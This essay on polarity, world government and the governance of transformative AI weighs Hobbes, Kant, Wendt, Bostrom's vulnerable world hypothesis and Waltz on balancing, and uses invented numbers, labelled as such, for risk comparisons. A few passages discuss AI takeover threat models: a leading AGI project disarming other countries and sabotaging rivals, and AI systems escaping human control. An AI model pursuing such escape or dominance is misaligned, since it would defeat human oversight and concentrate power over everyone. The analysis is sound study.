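# One World Power or Several: Managing Transformative Technology and the Stability of Competition Between Blocs

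## What unipolar, bipolar and multipolar mean, and what would count as stable

The world's nearly two hundred states have no government above them, and most keep their own armies. A few are so strong that all the others have to plan around them. Scholars of international relations call such a state a pole, and for decades they have argued about how many poles make for the safest world. Nuclear weapons made the answer matter more, and artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument. If a technology can wreck a country, or give one country power over all the rest, is it better for a single dominant authority to manage it, or for several powers to compete and hold one another in check?

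Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms. "One authority" may mean one very strong state, one government over all humankind, or one laboratory with a machine that nobody else has. "Stable" may mean that there is no war, or only that nothing changes.

### Counting poles

A pole is a state or bloc that no other can safely ignore or easily defeat. A bloc is a group of states that act together on security or technology, usually behind one leading member. A unipolar world has one pole, a bipolar world has two, and a multipolar world has three or more. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a report from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives the usual examples: American dominance after the Soviet collapse of 1991 (unipolar), the Cold War (bipolar) and Europe before the First World War (multipolar). Multipolar worlds have been by far the most common, so there are few unipolar or bipolar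 cases to compare them with.

Deciding which states count as poles is harder. Some researchers use a threshold: a system is unipolar if one state has half of its power resources (a blend of military strength, economic factors, industry and population), bipolar if two states hold half between them, and so on. Most researchers use their own judgement, and their judgements vary. The Stimson Center cites three analyses of 1919 that reached three different answers.

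Better figures would not settle the matter. The most widely used index of national power relies on measures such as population and steel production, which mattered for the mechanised wars of the twentieth century but would barely reflect a lead in computing. Economic output is a better guide to how powerful a state could become. The United States had the world's nineteenth-largest military in 1939 and by far the most powerful one five years later. But Qatar, though extremely rich per head, has about 300,000 citizens and could not field a large army.

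So scholars disagree about how many poles there are today. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), the political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth say that the United States has lost some of its dominance over the past twenty years but is still safely on top. In a later answer to critics, *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023), they return to the original meaning of polarity, the distribution of power resources. By that measure the world is closer to unipolar than to anything else, because the United States has the strongest military, the biggest economy, a vast share of the leading technology firms and the dominant alliances.

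Joshua Shifrinson, in *The End of the American Era*, accepts that the United States is the most powerful country but denies that this makes the world unipolar. His reason, given in Foreign Affairs' *Brooks and Wohlforth and Their Critics*, is that great powers have never had to be equals. Historians count Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan as poles because each could influence the calculations of other leading states in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war, and China easily meets that standard.

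Some scholars count only two poles. The Stimson Center quotes Øystein Tunsjø, who sees no third state within reach of the United States and China, and the Lowy Institute's *Asia Has No Hegemon* describes a "durable duopoly" in Asia, where the United States is only about ten percent more powerful than China. John Mearsheimer counts Russia as a third pole because he gives great weight to armed forces and to a nuclear arsenal that would survive an attack, and Russia has both. The Stimson Center itself concludes that the world is in "unbalanced multipolarity", in which a few states lead while power spreads to capable middle-sized ones.

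*Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* reports hardly any consensus about what polarity means or how to measure it. Few of these writers doubt that the United States comes first and China second, but they disagree about how close a state must come to the leader to count as a pole. For managing a dangerous technology, it is more useful to know which states could stop another from imposing its will, and that list is longer than any of the counts above.

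### One pole is not one government

In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro gives unipolarity three features. It is a system of legally separate states. It has only one great power, which faces no competitor. It is also anarchic, meaning that nobody, including the great power, has full control over the other states.

Other states in a unipolar world keep a good deal of freedom. They can arm, form alliances and refuse to follow the leading state. France and Germany refused to join the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, at the height of American dominance, and suffered no great harm for it. Monteiro divides the states below the top into minor powers, which cannot deter the leading state, and major powers, which can. A major power needs a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, so it can be far weaker than the leading state and still be very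 dangerous to attack. Monteiro puts every nuclear-armed state other than the United States in this group, which includes North Korea but not Japan.

If the leading state grew strong enough to control how all the others behaved abroad, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy. An empire also denies that the others are legally equal states.

World government is a separate idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as all humankind united under one common political authority. To be a government in any meaningful sense, that authority must be able to make and enforce binding rules. A conquering state could do this, but so could a federation that every country joined by treaty, provided that its members could no longer ignore its decisions.

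The broadest term is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses in *What is a Singleton?* for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent threats to its supremacy, including internal ones, and controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a universal moral code that people enforced on one another. The United States today is not a singleton, because it cannot keep China from challenging its position.

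### Three counts that come apart

Writers on the subject often shift between three numbers: how many great powers there are, how many authorities make binding rules, and how many organisations control the technology.

Suppose one state is far more powerful than any other and is home to the five rival AI companies that control the technology. The world is then unipolar, though nearly two hundred governments make binding rules, each on its own territory. The five companies may race one another as recklessly as hostile countries would, because their home state's dominance does not by itself slow them down.

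If many states pooled their efforts in one shared project, a single organisation could control the technology in a world with three poles. Conversely, a world government could make the binding rules while fifty laboratories, licensed by that government, controlled the technology. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, is a loose precedent for a shared project. Its first governing agreement ran for a limited time, with a commitment to renegotiate it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses Intelsat as a model for an AI project.

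Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949. Monteiro still does not class those years as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass.

An argument about one of these numbers does not apply to the others without further argument. Even if the Cold War showed that two superpowers can avoid fighting each other, it does not follow that two AI laboratories are safer than five. Similarly, a case for having only one AI project in the world is not by itself a case for world government, though the next part explains the conditions under which the project might become one.

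### What makes a technology transformative

Most inventions spread long before anyone can rule the world with them. AI might be an exception, and the reasons rest on four terms.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ in how much ability they require. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require AGI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people. Bostrom, in a definition quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), describes it as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could exceed humans by as much as humans exceed field mice.

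An intelligence explosion might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Once AI systems can do the work of improving AI, each generation helps build a better one, which is better at building the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in the 1960s and thought it would "unquestionably" follow from the first machine more intelligent than any human.

Others do question it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) contains the objection that disruptive innovation depends on empirical investigation, which takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the reaction. The objection is more to the speed of the process than to its direction, but speed matters because a slow explosion gives rivals time to catch up.

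If the others cannot catch up, the leader may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others if it chooses. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects some strong statements of this idea. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, finds it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive, and he thinks the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Nobody has been able to test these forecasts.

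Forethought says that how far the leader pulls ahead depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the leading project can achieve without outside suppliers. If improvement is fast and long-lasting, and the project can achieve most of it alone, the project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, bloodlessly disarm other countries and sabotage their attempts to follow. Forethought calls this speculative, and its other scenarios include one in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and not much happens.

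A possible decisive lead is one of three properties that make a technology transformative for politics. Another is destructive power in few hands. With nuclear weapons, a small group of people can already order the death of millions in an afternoon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists highly destructive technologies and mechanisms that concentrate power separately in its chapter list. This division is sensible because a weapon can be very destructive without helping anyone to govern.

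The third property is change too fast for diplomacy to keep up with. The chapter "A century in a decade" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about the last hundred years of progress compressed into ten. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, twenty-three years after Hiroshima. At ten times the pace, diplomats would have a little over two years to produce such a treaty.

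Forethought describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can step in. A government-led project has no government above it, but other countries could still restrain it and gain access to the technology by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make advanced chips. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain, since it might contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside. If nobody stopped the leading project in time, the organisation that controlled the technology would become the only pole, and then the only authority whose rules mattered.

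### Four tests in place of "stability"

Political scientists usually compare such arrangements by their stability, but they have disagreed about what the word means. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of polarity, used it in 1964 to mean both durability and peaceful adjustment. By 1979 he had dropped peace and kept durability, and in 1993 he called the earlier mixture a mistake. Wohlforth's 1999 definition included peace again. Monteiro, who traces this history in a footnote, abandoned the word. A definition can also rule out a stable unipolar world before any evidence is considered, for example by requiring that no state dominate a stable system.

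It is better to judge stability by four separate tests. An arrangement is peaceful if there is no war between great powers, and durable if it lasts. It is technically safe if the technology causes no catastrophe, whether through an accident, a theft or an AI system that escapes human control. It is free from domination if no one rules everyone unchecked.

Peace and durability do not always go together. Europe had several great powers for some three centuries before 1945, and they fought one another repeatedly. The bipolar world of the Cold War lasted less than half a century, but its two superpowers never fought a direct war.

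The peace test also has a built-in bias toward unipolarity, because great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one. Monteiro accepts this but points out that a unipolar world can have plenty of other wars. He counts four interstate wars involving American forces in the first two decades after the Cold War. If rivals would go to war to prevent a single power from emerging, that war should also count against unipolarity.

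Technical safety is a separate matter, which depends partly on how careful laboratories are. Two hostile blocs might each run careful laboratories and never have an accident, while a peaceful world state might put one careless laboratory in charge of everything, leaving nobody outside to notice an error or survive it.

The clearest conflict is between freedom from domination and the other criteria. Under a tyrannical world government with surveillance so good that no opposition could ever form, there would be no great-power wars because there would be no other powers. The government might also be very strict about dangerous research. Bostrom thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could make a singleton "perpetually stable". This world would meet the criteria of peace and durability, and quite possibly technical safety, but would completely fail on freedom from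 domination.

Immanuel Kant doubted that a universal monarchy would last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that it would end in the "graveyard of freedom", but he also expected such a despotism to lapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government extends its range. This was reasonable in 1795, when orders travelled by horse, but it is much less clear whether it would hold for a government that could watch everyone at once.

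Durability counts in favour of an arrangement only when the arrangement does tolerably well on the other tests. A world tyranny would be a disaster even if it collapsed after twenty years, and far worse if it lasted.

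## The case for and against a world government

The best-known argument for a world government compares states with people. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living without any government, a condition he called the state of nature. Even the weak can kill the strong there, so everyone lives in fear, and everyone gains by obeying a common power that keeps the peace. Applied to states, the argument has four steps:

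1. People without a common power are in constant danger from one another.
2. The danger makes it rational for them to give up the use of force in exchange for protection.
3. States stand towards one another as those people did.
4. So states should submit to a common power too.

Hobbes himself did not accept the third step, and his reply was a good one for the world of 1651. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that states protect the industry of their subjects, so a world of many states does not bring the misery that people suffer without a government. A farmer can plough his field and sell his grain while his king is on bad terms with neighbouring kings. States are also much harder to destroy than people. Hobbes thought that leagues between states were lawful, and profitable while they lasted, and he saw little reason to go further.

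### After the atomic bomb

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that the right scale for organising security depends on how destructive weapons are. Gunpowder and artillery helped large states to absorb small ones, and in his view nuclear missiles have made large states obsolete too. He compares today's states to eggs, whose shells a determined attacker can easily shatter. If an attacker can destroy a state in an afternoon, the third step looks true after all.

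In 1946, Albert Einstein called for a world government with a constitution that the nations had approved, judges to settle their conflicts, and sole control of offensive weapons. His proposal went well beyond the American government's Baruch Plan of the same year, which dealt only with atomic energy. Soviet leaders condemned Western proposals for world government as attempts to impose "American monopolistic capitalism" on everyone.

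In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) accepts Deudney's argument but finds two gaps in it, one of which he takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A murderer in the state of nature may well survive his crime, but a state that attacks a nuclear power cannot expect to survive the war. Fear of retaliation therefore keeps the peace among states in a way that it cannot among individuals, and states may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. But deterrence works only on leaders who weigh the consequences, and a false alarm could start a war that nobody wanted. Kavka's argument therefore explains why states have not submitted to a common power, but it does not show that they are safe without one.

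The other gap concerns how a government begins. Hobbes was telling people to obey a state that already existed. People who have no state and do not trust one another cannot rely on a contract until somebody can enforce it. If they appoint soldiers and police to do so, the soldiers and police will need somebody to protect them from each other. So nobody would dare to disarm first, even though everybody might be better off under a common power.

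### Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable

Wendt tries to close these gaps by adding a motive other than fear. People and groups also want recognition, by which he means that others accept that they have a standing of their own and are owed reasons for how they are treated. As long as states are sovereign, any state can decide by itself that outsiders no longer count and may be killed. Recognition on those terms is a favour, and he argues that people will keep struggling until it becomes an enforced right.

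The rivalry of states, meanwhile, makes their weapons steadily more destructive, and the weapons spread. Small states and armed groups become able to threaten great powers (Wendt mentions North Korea and al-Qaeda). In the end, he thinks, the great powers will find it more dangerous to hold out than to join. He describes five stages:

- a system of states that treat one another as enemies
- a society of states that accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars
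- a world society that settles disputes without violence
- collective security, in which an attack on one member is an attack on all
- a world state, which can compel its members to cooperate

His own guess is that the last stage will arrive within 100 to 200 years, though nothing in the theory depends on the date.

Wendt's world state would need a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, but he does not think it would need a single army, a single leader or control over culture and local politics. National armies could enforce its decisions under contract, much as NATO's members might. He thinks a completed European Union, extended worldwide, would qualify.

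Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that human free will can overcome almost anything except death. Wendt's theory is also hard to test. It has no timetable, and he expects greater progress to follow every setback, so no setback counts against it. He makes an exception only for shocks from outside the system, such as plague or an asteroid. These objections still leave a more modest claim, that powerful states have more to gain from a common authority as weapons grow more destructive and spread more widely. This puts pressure on states to form one, but they have resisted pressures before.

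*The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, a 2008 essay, reported that the idea had returned to mainstream scholarship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Luis Cabrera among the writers whose work has since revived the practical case for a world state. Wendt (2015) still defended the claim in his 2003 article that a world state is inevitable.

### Coordination and the vulnerable world hypothesis

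Nick Bostrom argues that a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level, would avoid some dangers that arise because many independent powers each gain by doing what harms them all. The plainest example is an arms race, since a singleton would have no rivals. He also gives less familiar examples, such as a rush to colonise space that burns up the resources the powers were competing for. His argument does not depend on a theory of history.

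The argument shows only that a singleton could solve such problems, not that it would. A reader commenting on *Singleton*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the risks and benefits of world government, wrote that bringing all states under one government would probably turn wars between states into conflicts between interest groups within one state. Existing governments face secession, revolution and terrorism, and a world government would rule a more diverse population than any of them.

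*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) greatly raises the stakes in the case for coordination. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out grey partly through luck, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, no government could have kept the secret for long or cleared the world of glass, and even one person in a million wanting to destroy a city would have been far too many.

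The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will at some point bring capabilities that almost guarantee the devastation of civilisation by default. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. "By default" means while the world remains in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept their own people reliably enough to stop every seriously illegal act. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely, with many people acting for their own gain and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves.

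Bostrom does not expect much from changing people's motives. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the danger from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, since a handful could be enough. The two remaining remedies are preventive policing, which would let each state stop any individual or small group before it acted, and global governance, which would make states cooperate even where they had strong reasons to cheat.

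Different black balls call for different remedies. Nuclear bombs that were easy to make would require policing. A weapon that rewarded whoever struck first would require global governance, because a state's control over its own citizens does not reduce its temptation to attack a rival. Such control might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world would need both policing and global governance, since a single state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else.

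Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. It sends video and sound to computers, which flag suspicious activity to officers who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He also thinks the world might have to build it before any black ball appeared, because it might have only hours or days of warning.

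He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. Neither man can prove his point, because nobody can estimate how many black balls remain in the urn.

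Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not show that a world government is necessary. The governance that Bostrom describes only has to prevent the worst failures of cooperation, and can leave trade, culture and most laws alone. It need not be fully legitimate either. He says it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The hypothesis therefore supports a unipolar world about as well as a federation, and it is no help in judging which of them people could live under safely.

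### Despotism, distance and civil war

Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and that its laws would be too weak to hold it together. These fears seem to conflict, and John Rawls later treated them as alternatives. He thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife as regions fought for their freedom.

Scholars disagree about what Kant was objecting to, and the answer determines which world governments his objection applies to. Bo Fang describes the main readings in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024). Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant opposed only the creation of a world state by violence, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as an attack on colonialism. Neither objection would apply to a federation that countries joined freely. B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think Kant feared that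 a single state would erase the differences between peoples. Ingeborg Maus thinks he was worried about how large a territory democracy can govern.

Fang rejects all of these. Kant knew that most states had begun in violence and did not consider them all despotic for that reason. He defined despotism as rule in which whoever makes the laws also carries them out, and he did not see democracy as the cure because he thought a democracy could do this as easily as a king. On Fang's reading, rulers are restrained by a public that argues about politics and educates itself by doing so. People take part in that argument when they can see what a decision means for their own lives. The affairs of a world state would be too remote and abstract to hold their attention, so even a world republic that everyone had joined freely would be in more danger of despotism than an ordinary country.

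There is a little evidence for this in a review, cited by Fang, that found less political participation in larger municipalities. Findings about towns may not apply to a whole planet, however, and large democracies have survived with many citizens who pay little attention. Modern communications have made it easier to enforce laws at a distance, but they do not make people care about the routine work of a distant government. Fang also points out that rulers have better means and stronger motives than citizens to exploit new technology.

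Federalism is the usual answer to Kant. Thomas Pogge proposes dividing final authority, so that a world body has it on some matters and states have it on others. Debra Satz calls the choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma. Wendt adds that sovereignty is itself despotic towards outsiders, and asks to whom the United States was accountable for the civilians it had killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. This is a fair criticism of the present system, but it does not show that a world government would be any more accountable to the people it harmed.

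Kenneth Waltz, the theorist of polarity, expected a world government to behave like other governments and pursue its own interests at the expense of the states beneath it. Federalism only partly answers this objection. Critics who follow Waltz fear that resistance to a world government would lead to endless civil wars. If the centre could disarm every country, every faction would need to control it, or at least keep it out of its enemies' hands. A more powerful centre would give them more reason to fight over it.

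A federation lowers the stakes by giving the central government fewer powers. It cannot lower them very far, because even Einstein's minimum includes control of all offensive weapons, the power that distrustful groups would most fear to see in the wrong hands. Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who supported global reform, thought that a world government would have to rule by authoritarian methods unless the world first became a much more cohesive society. If he was right, groups would have to trust each other before forming the government that is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

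Michael Walzer worries that a world government would threaten diversity. He argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions survive only if they can keep a certain distance from everyone else, which the rules of a global state would not allow. He also thinks that people pursue their many different values best when there are many agents, and he calls the dream of a single enlightened agent a delusion.

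Bostrom replies that a singleton could contain many groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and that a good one might deliberately preserve different kinds of society. Nancy Kokaz reverses Walzer's argument, saying that global capitalism is already weakening local communities and that it might take a global state to protect them. Both replies show that diversity could survive under one authority, but only with that authority's permission, and a community that lost this permission would have nowhere else to go.

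### A tyranny with no neighbours

Bad governments have usually had neighbours that limited the damage they did, but a world government would have none. Bostrom lists several ways in which neighbours help. A state that ruins its economy falls behind its competitors. Other states may invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign science and technology spread into it, and the sight of happier countries encourages reformers and rebels.

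Fang reports that Kant wrote that the danger of war was the one thing that still moderated despotism, because a mighty state needs wealth and people do not create wealth without some freedom. A world ruler would have no rival to keep up with, and so could let the economy stagnate.

Tyrannies fall through outside pressure or internal opposition. A world state would face no outside pressure, so if surveillance also prevented internal opposition, a world tyranny might never end.

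The premise that internal opposition and change would fail is doubtful. *Singleton* offers some evidence against it. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal from within after Stalin and Mao died, and the essay concludes from an informal reading of history that dictatorships are not very stable. Britain installed many surveillance cameras without becoming repressive. Wendt also thinks that a world empire would eventually break up, because subjects who lacked recognition would keep fighting to get it.

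However, nearly all of this evidence comes from countries that had neighbours. The same essay asks whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have collapsed if so many of their people had not been able to leave. Isolated societies would be a better guide. The essay suggests Tokugawa Japan, but finds no good example of a large, isolated and recent democracy. Wendt's confidence that victims will revolt also depends on their still being able to. One common way for a regime to fall is for its guards to change sides, but a tyrant would need fewer loyal people if machines did most of the watching and policing.

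Bostrom acknowledges that a surveillance system built with good intentions would bring the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler could use the existing system to impose tyranny. He suggests designing it so that several independent parties must agree before it operates. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might reduce the overall risk of tyranny by forestalling a more reckless one during an emergency. That is possible, but anyone who wanted to build such a system for worse reasons would make the same argument.

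### The cost of getting there

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent federation, with a congress to judge their disputes and a duty to make war together on any member that defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan was rational. He wrote that if the federation existed for a single day, it would last forever, because everyone would see the benefit. But he thought the princes would never agree to it, so only a revolution could bring it about, and the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

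This objection applies to founding a world government by force, not to a voluntary union, and the European Union shows that states can pool some of their powers without conquest. James Burnham, an American political thinker, believed that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest, which would rule out a voluntary union. According to *Singleton*, regimes are especially likely to get worse just after a violent transition, and severe declines become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. A world government founded in war would therefore be more likely to become the permanent tyranny that its critics fear.

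### A comparison with invented numbers

A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that a world of separate states runs a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophic war each year. Its chance of avoiding such a war for a century is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 percent, so the risk over the century is about 39 percent. Suppose also that a world government would reduce the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, all of it from civil war. The risk over a century would then be just under 10 percent, about 30 percentage points lower.

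The reduction in war risk must be weighed against a one-off risk that the government becomes a permanent tyranny. Only the extra risk counts, because a tyrant might also conquer a world of separate states. If permanent tyranny is as bad as a catastrophic war, world government is the better choice as long as the extra risk of tyranny is below 30 percent. If tyranny is five times as bad, the limit is 6 percent. The limit is the reduction in war risk divided by how many times worse tyranny would be than war. The table changes one assumption at a time.

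| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Reduction in war risk, in percentage points | Highest acceptable extra tyranny risk if tyranny is as bad as war | The same if tyranny is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 30% | 6.0% |
| Separate states run only a 0.25% yearly risk | 13 | 13% | 2.5% |
| Civil wars keep the world government's yearly risk at 0.4% | 6 | 6% | 1.3% |
| Founding the government brings a 10% risk of catastrophic war | 21 | 21% | 4.2% |
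| The comparison covers 500 years | 52 | 52% | 10.5% |

Waltz's objection about civil wars makes the largest difference in the table. If world government merely replaces wars between states with civil wars, very little benefit is left to weigh against the risk of tyranny. Rousseau's objection, the risk of founding the government, reduces the benefit by about a third with these numbers, and would eliminate it if that risk were high enough.

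The longer period favours world government less than it seems to. A tyranny that lasts 500 years is much worse than one that lasts 100, so the harm ratio should rise with the period. If it rises fivefold, from 5 to 25, the acceptable risk of tyranny drops to about 2 percent.

People will disagree about that ratio more than about any other input. Survivors of a war that killed 15 percent of humanity could rebuild, whereas a permanent tyranny allows no recovery, so someone who thinks in centuries may consider the tyranny a hundred times worse. If the war would kill everyone, the ratio could fall below one, and even a substantial risk of tyranny might be worth taking to avoid it.

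The calculation also assumes a constant yearly risk of war and a one-time risk of tyranny, and both assumptions are open to challenge. If the yearly risk of war stayed at 0.5 percent for only twenty years and then dropped to 0.05 percent, separate states would face a 13 percent risk over the century instead of 39 percent. If a world government could turn tyrannical in any year, a yearly chance of 0.3 percent would mean a 26 percent chance over a hundred years.

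### Restraint without a ruler

Deudney, whose image of states as eggs did much to strengthen the case for world government, has since rejected that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he now considers a world state impractical and the idea dead. He instead proposes a "negarchic" order, meant to be neither anarchy nor hierarchy, in which states accept binding limits and duties towards one another but no authority above them gives orders. Two nuclear powers that dismantled most of their missiles and let each other's inspectors into the silos would be taking a step in that direction, because each would give up some freedom without answering to a higher authority.

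The attraction of an arrangement without a central authority is that there is no centre to capture. Wendt argues that this is also its weakness, because any arrangement short of a world state leaves great powers able to use force without authorisation. A member can leave and rearm, and the others have no right to stop it. The record of voluntary restraint gives his argument some support. Bostrom notes that decades of effort to reduce the danger of nuclear war have produced only limited disarmament, although both superpowers accepted that the danger was real.

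Mutual restraint can be the better choice even if it prevents war less effectively than a world government. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it cut the yearly risk of catastrophic war from 0.5 to 0.3 percent and added no risk of tyranny. The risk over a century would fall from 39 to 26 percent, less than half the reduction the world government achieved. If permanent tyranny is five times as bad as war, the world government would still be the better choice only if its extra risk of tyranny stayed below about 3 percent. Whether restraint could achieve even that much depends on how rival powers treat one another without a higher authority.

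## Theories of how rival powers check or provoke one another

A state with no government above it has to protect itself, mostly with weapons and allies. In his late Cold War essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz points out that a very weak state tempts others to attack it, while a very strong one frightens them into arming and joining forces. Scholars call this second reaction balancing. If balancing always worked, no state could ever rule the rest, and nobody would need a world government to prevent that. How well it works may depend on the number of great powers, and scholars have argued about the best number since the 1960s.

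### Two powers or several

Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, and he developed the argument into a full theory in 1979. His main reasons are that two powers depend less on allies and watch each other more closely than several would.

When several powers are about equal, none is safe without allies, so each must keep the allies it has. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Russia had to stand by France for much the same reason. The weaker or more reckless partner could commit the whole alliance, and the others could not restrain it. Waltz contrasts this with 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and hoped that the United States would have to go along. The United States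 instead opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because it did not need either ally to be safe from the Soviet Union.

Two powers also watch each other closely. When there are several powers, each can hope that another will deal with an aggressor, which lets the aggressor hope to go unopposed. German leaders before both world wars gambled that their opponents would not unite. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, could dismiss the crisis over Czechoslovakia as a quarrel among people his country knew nothing about. President Truman could not have said that about the Koreans in 1950, because each superpower saw any loss of its own as a gain for the other.

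Waltz (2000) also argued that strength gets harder to estimate as the number of powers grows, because a government has to judge coalitions as well as states. If every power joins one of two opposing sides, two powers can line up in only one way, three powers in three ways, and five in fifteen.

Two powers that watch each other this closely also overreact. Waltz thought overreaction was much less dangerous than miscalculation, because at worst it wasted money on arms and led to limited wars. But the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, and his ranking holds only as long as such wars stay limited. He also thought the superpowers had few occasions to quarrel because their economies hardly depended on each other. That reasoning would not apply to two powers that traded heavily.

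Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, came to the opposite conclusion in the same year. They expected wars to become rarer and milder as the number of powers rose above two. In a world of two powers, their rivalry is the only relationship that matters. But n powers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five powers form ten, and with more pairs, interests are more likely to cut across one another. Two states that quarrel over a border may need each other's help against a third, which gives both a reason to keep the quarrel small.

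As a power gains rivals, it also has less attention for each one. A power with one rival can give it all the attention it has for rivals. With two rivals the average share is 50 percent, and with four it is 25 percent. An arms race continues only if each government notices and answers what the other builds, and a government with more states to watch will do less of both.

Waltz thinks that the close attention two powers pay to each other makes them careful, whereas Deutsch and Singer think that it makes them hostile.

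The arithmetic alone does not show whether adding powers makes war less likely, because each of the ten pairs could also go to war. If the risk of war within a pair is proportional to the attention its members pay each other, the total risk rises with the number of powers. If it is proportional to the square of that attention, as it might be if a war needed both sides to be preoccupied with each other, the total risk falls as the number of powers grows. The table sets the risk in a world of two powers at 1.

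| Great powers | Pairs | Average attention per rival | Total risk, if proportional to attention | Total risk, if proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

So five powers could be two and a half times as dangerous as two, or just over a third safer. Averages also hide uneven rivalries, such as when two of the five powers think only about each other.

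In a footnote, Deutsch and Singer say that their argument leaves out radical changes in weapons, which is a large omission for anyone applying it to a transformative technology. Another footnote cites the historian Arnold Toynbee on the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. A world of many powers can for a long time prevent any one of them from winning and still lose most of its members.

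*International Subsystems* (Michael Haas, 1970) summarises Richard Rosecrance's 1966 case for a middle position between a world of two powers and a world of several. He expected a world of two powers to have many crises, spirals of hostility and no chance of a thaw. A world of several, he thought, would have fewer arms races and less obsession with any one enemy, but more conflicts, with less predictable outcomes. He therefore recommended a "bi-multipolar" world, with two leading powers and several others strong enough to matter. The two leading powers would keep order among the others, which would mediate between the two.

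He was too pessimistic about thaws between the superpowers, since they signed a treaty limiting missile defences only six years later. A mixed world might also combine the wrong features, with two hostile leaders each tied to several unreliable allies. Haas noted that hardly anyone had yet tested these ideas against the record of war.

### One clear leader

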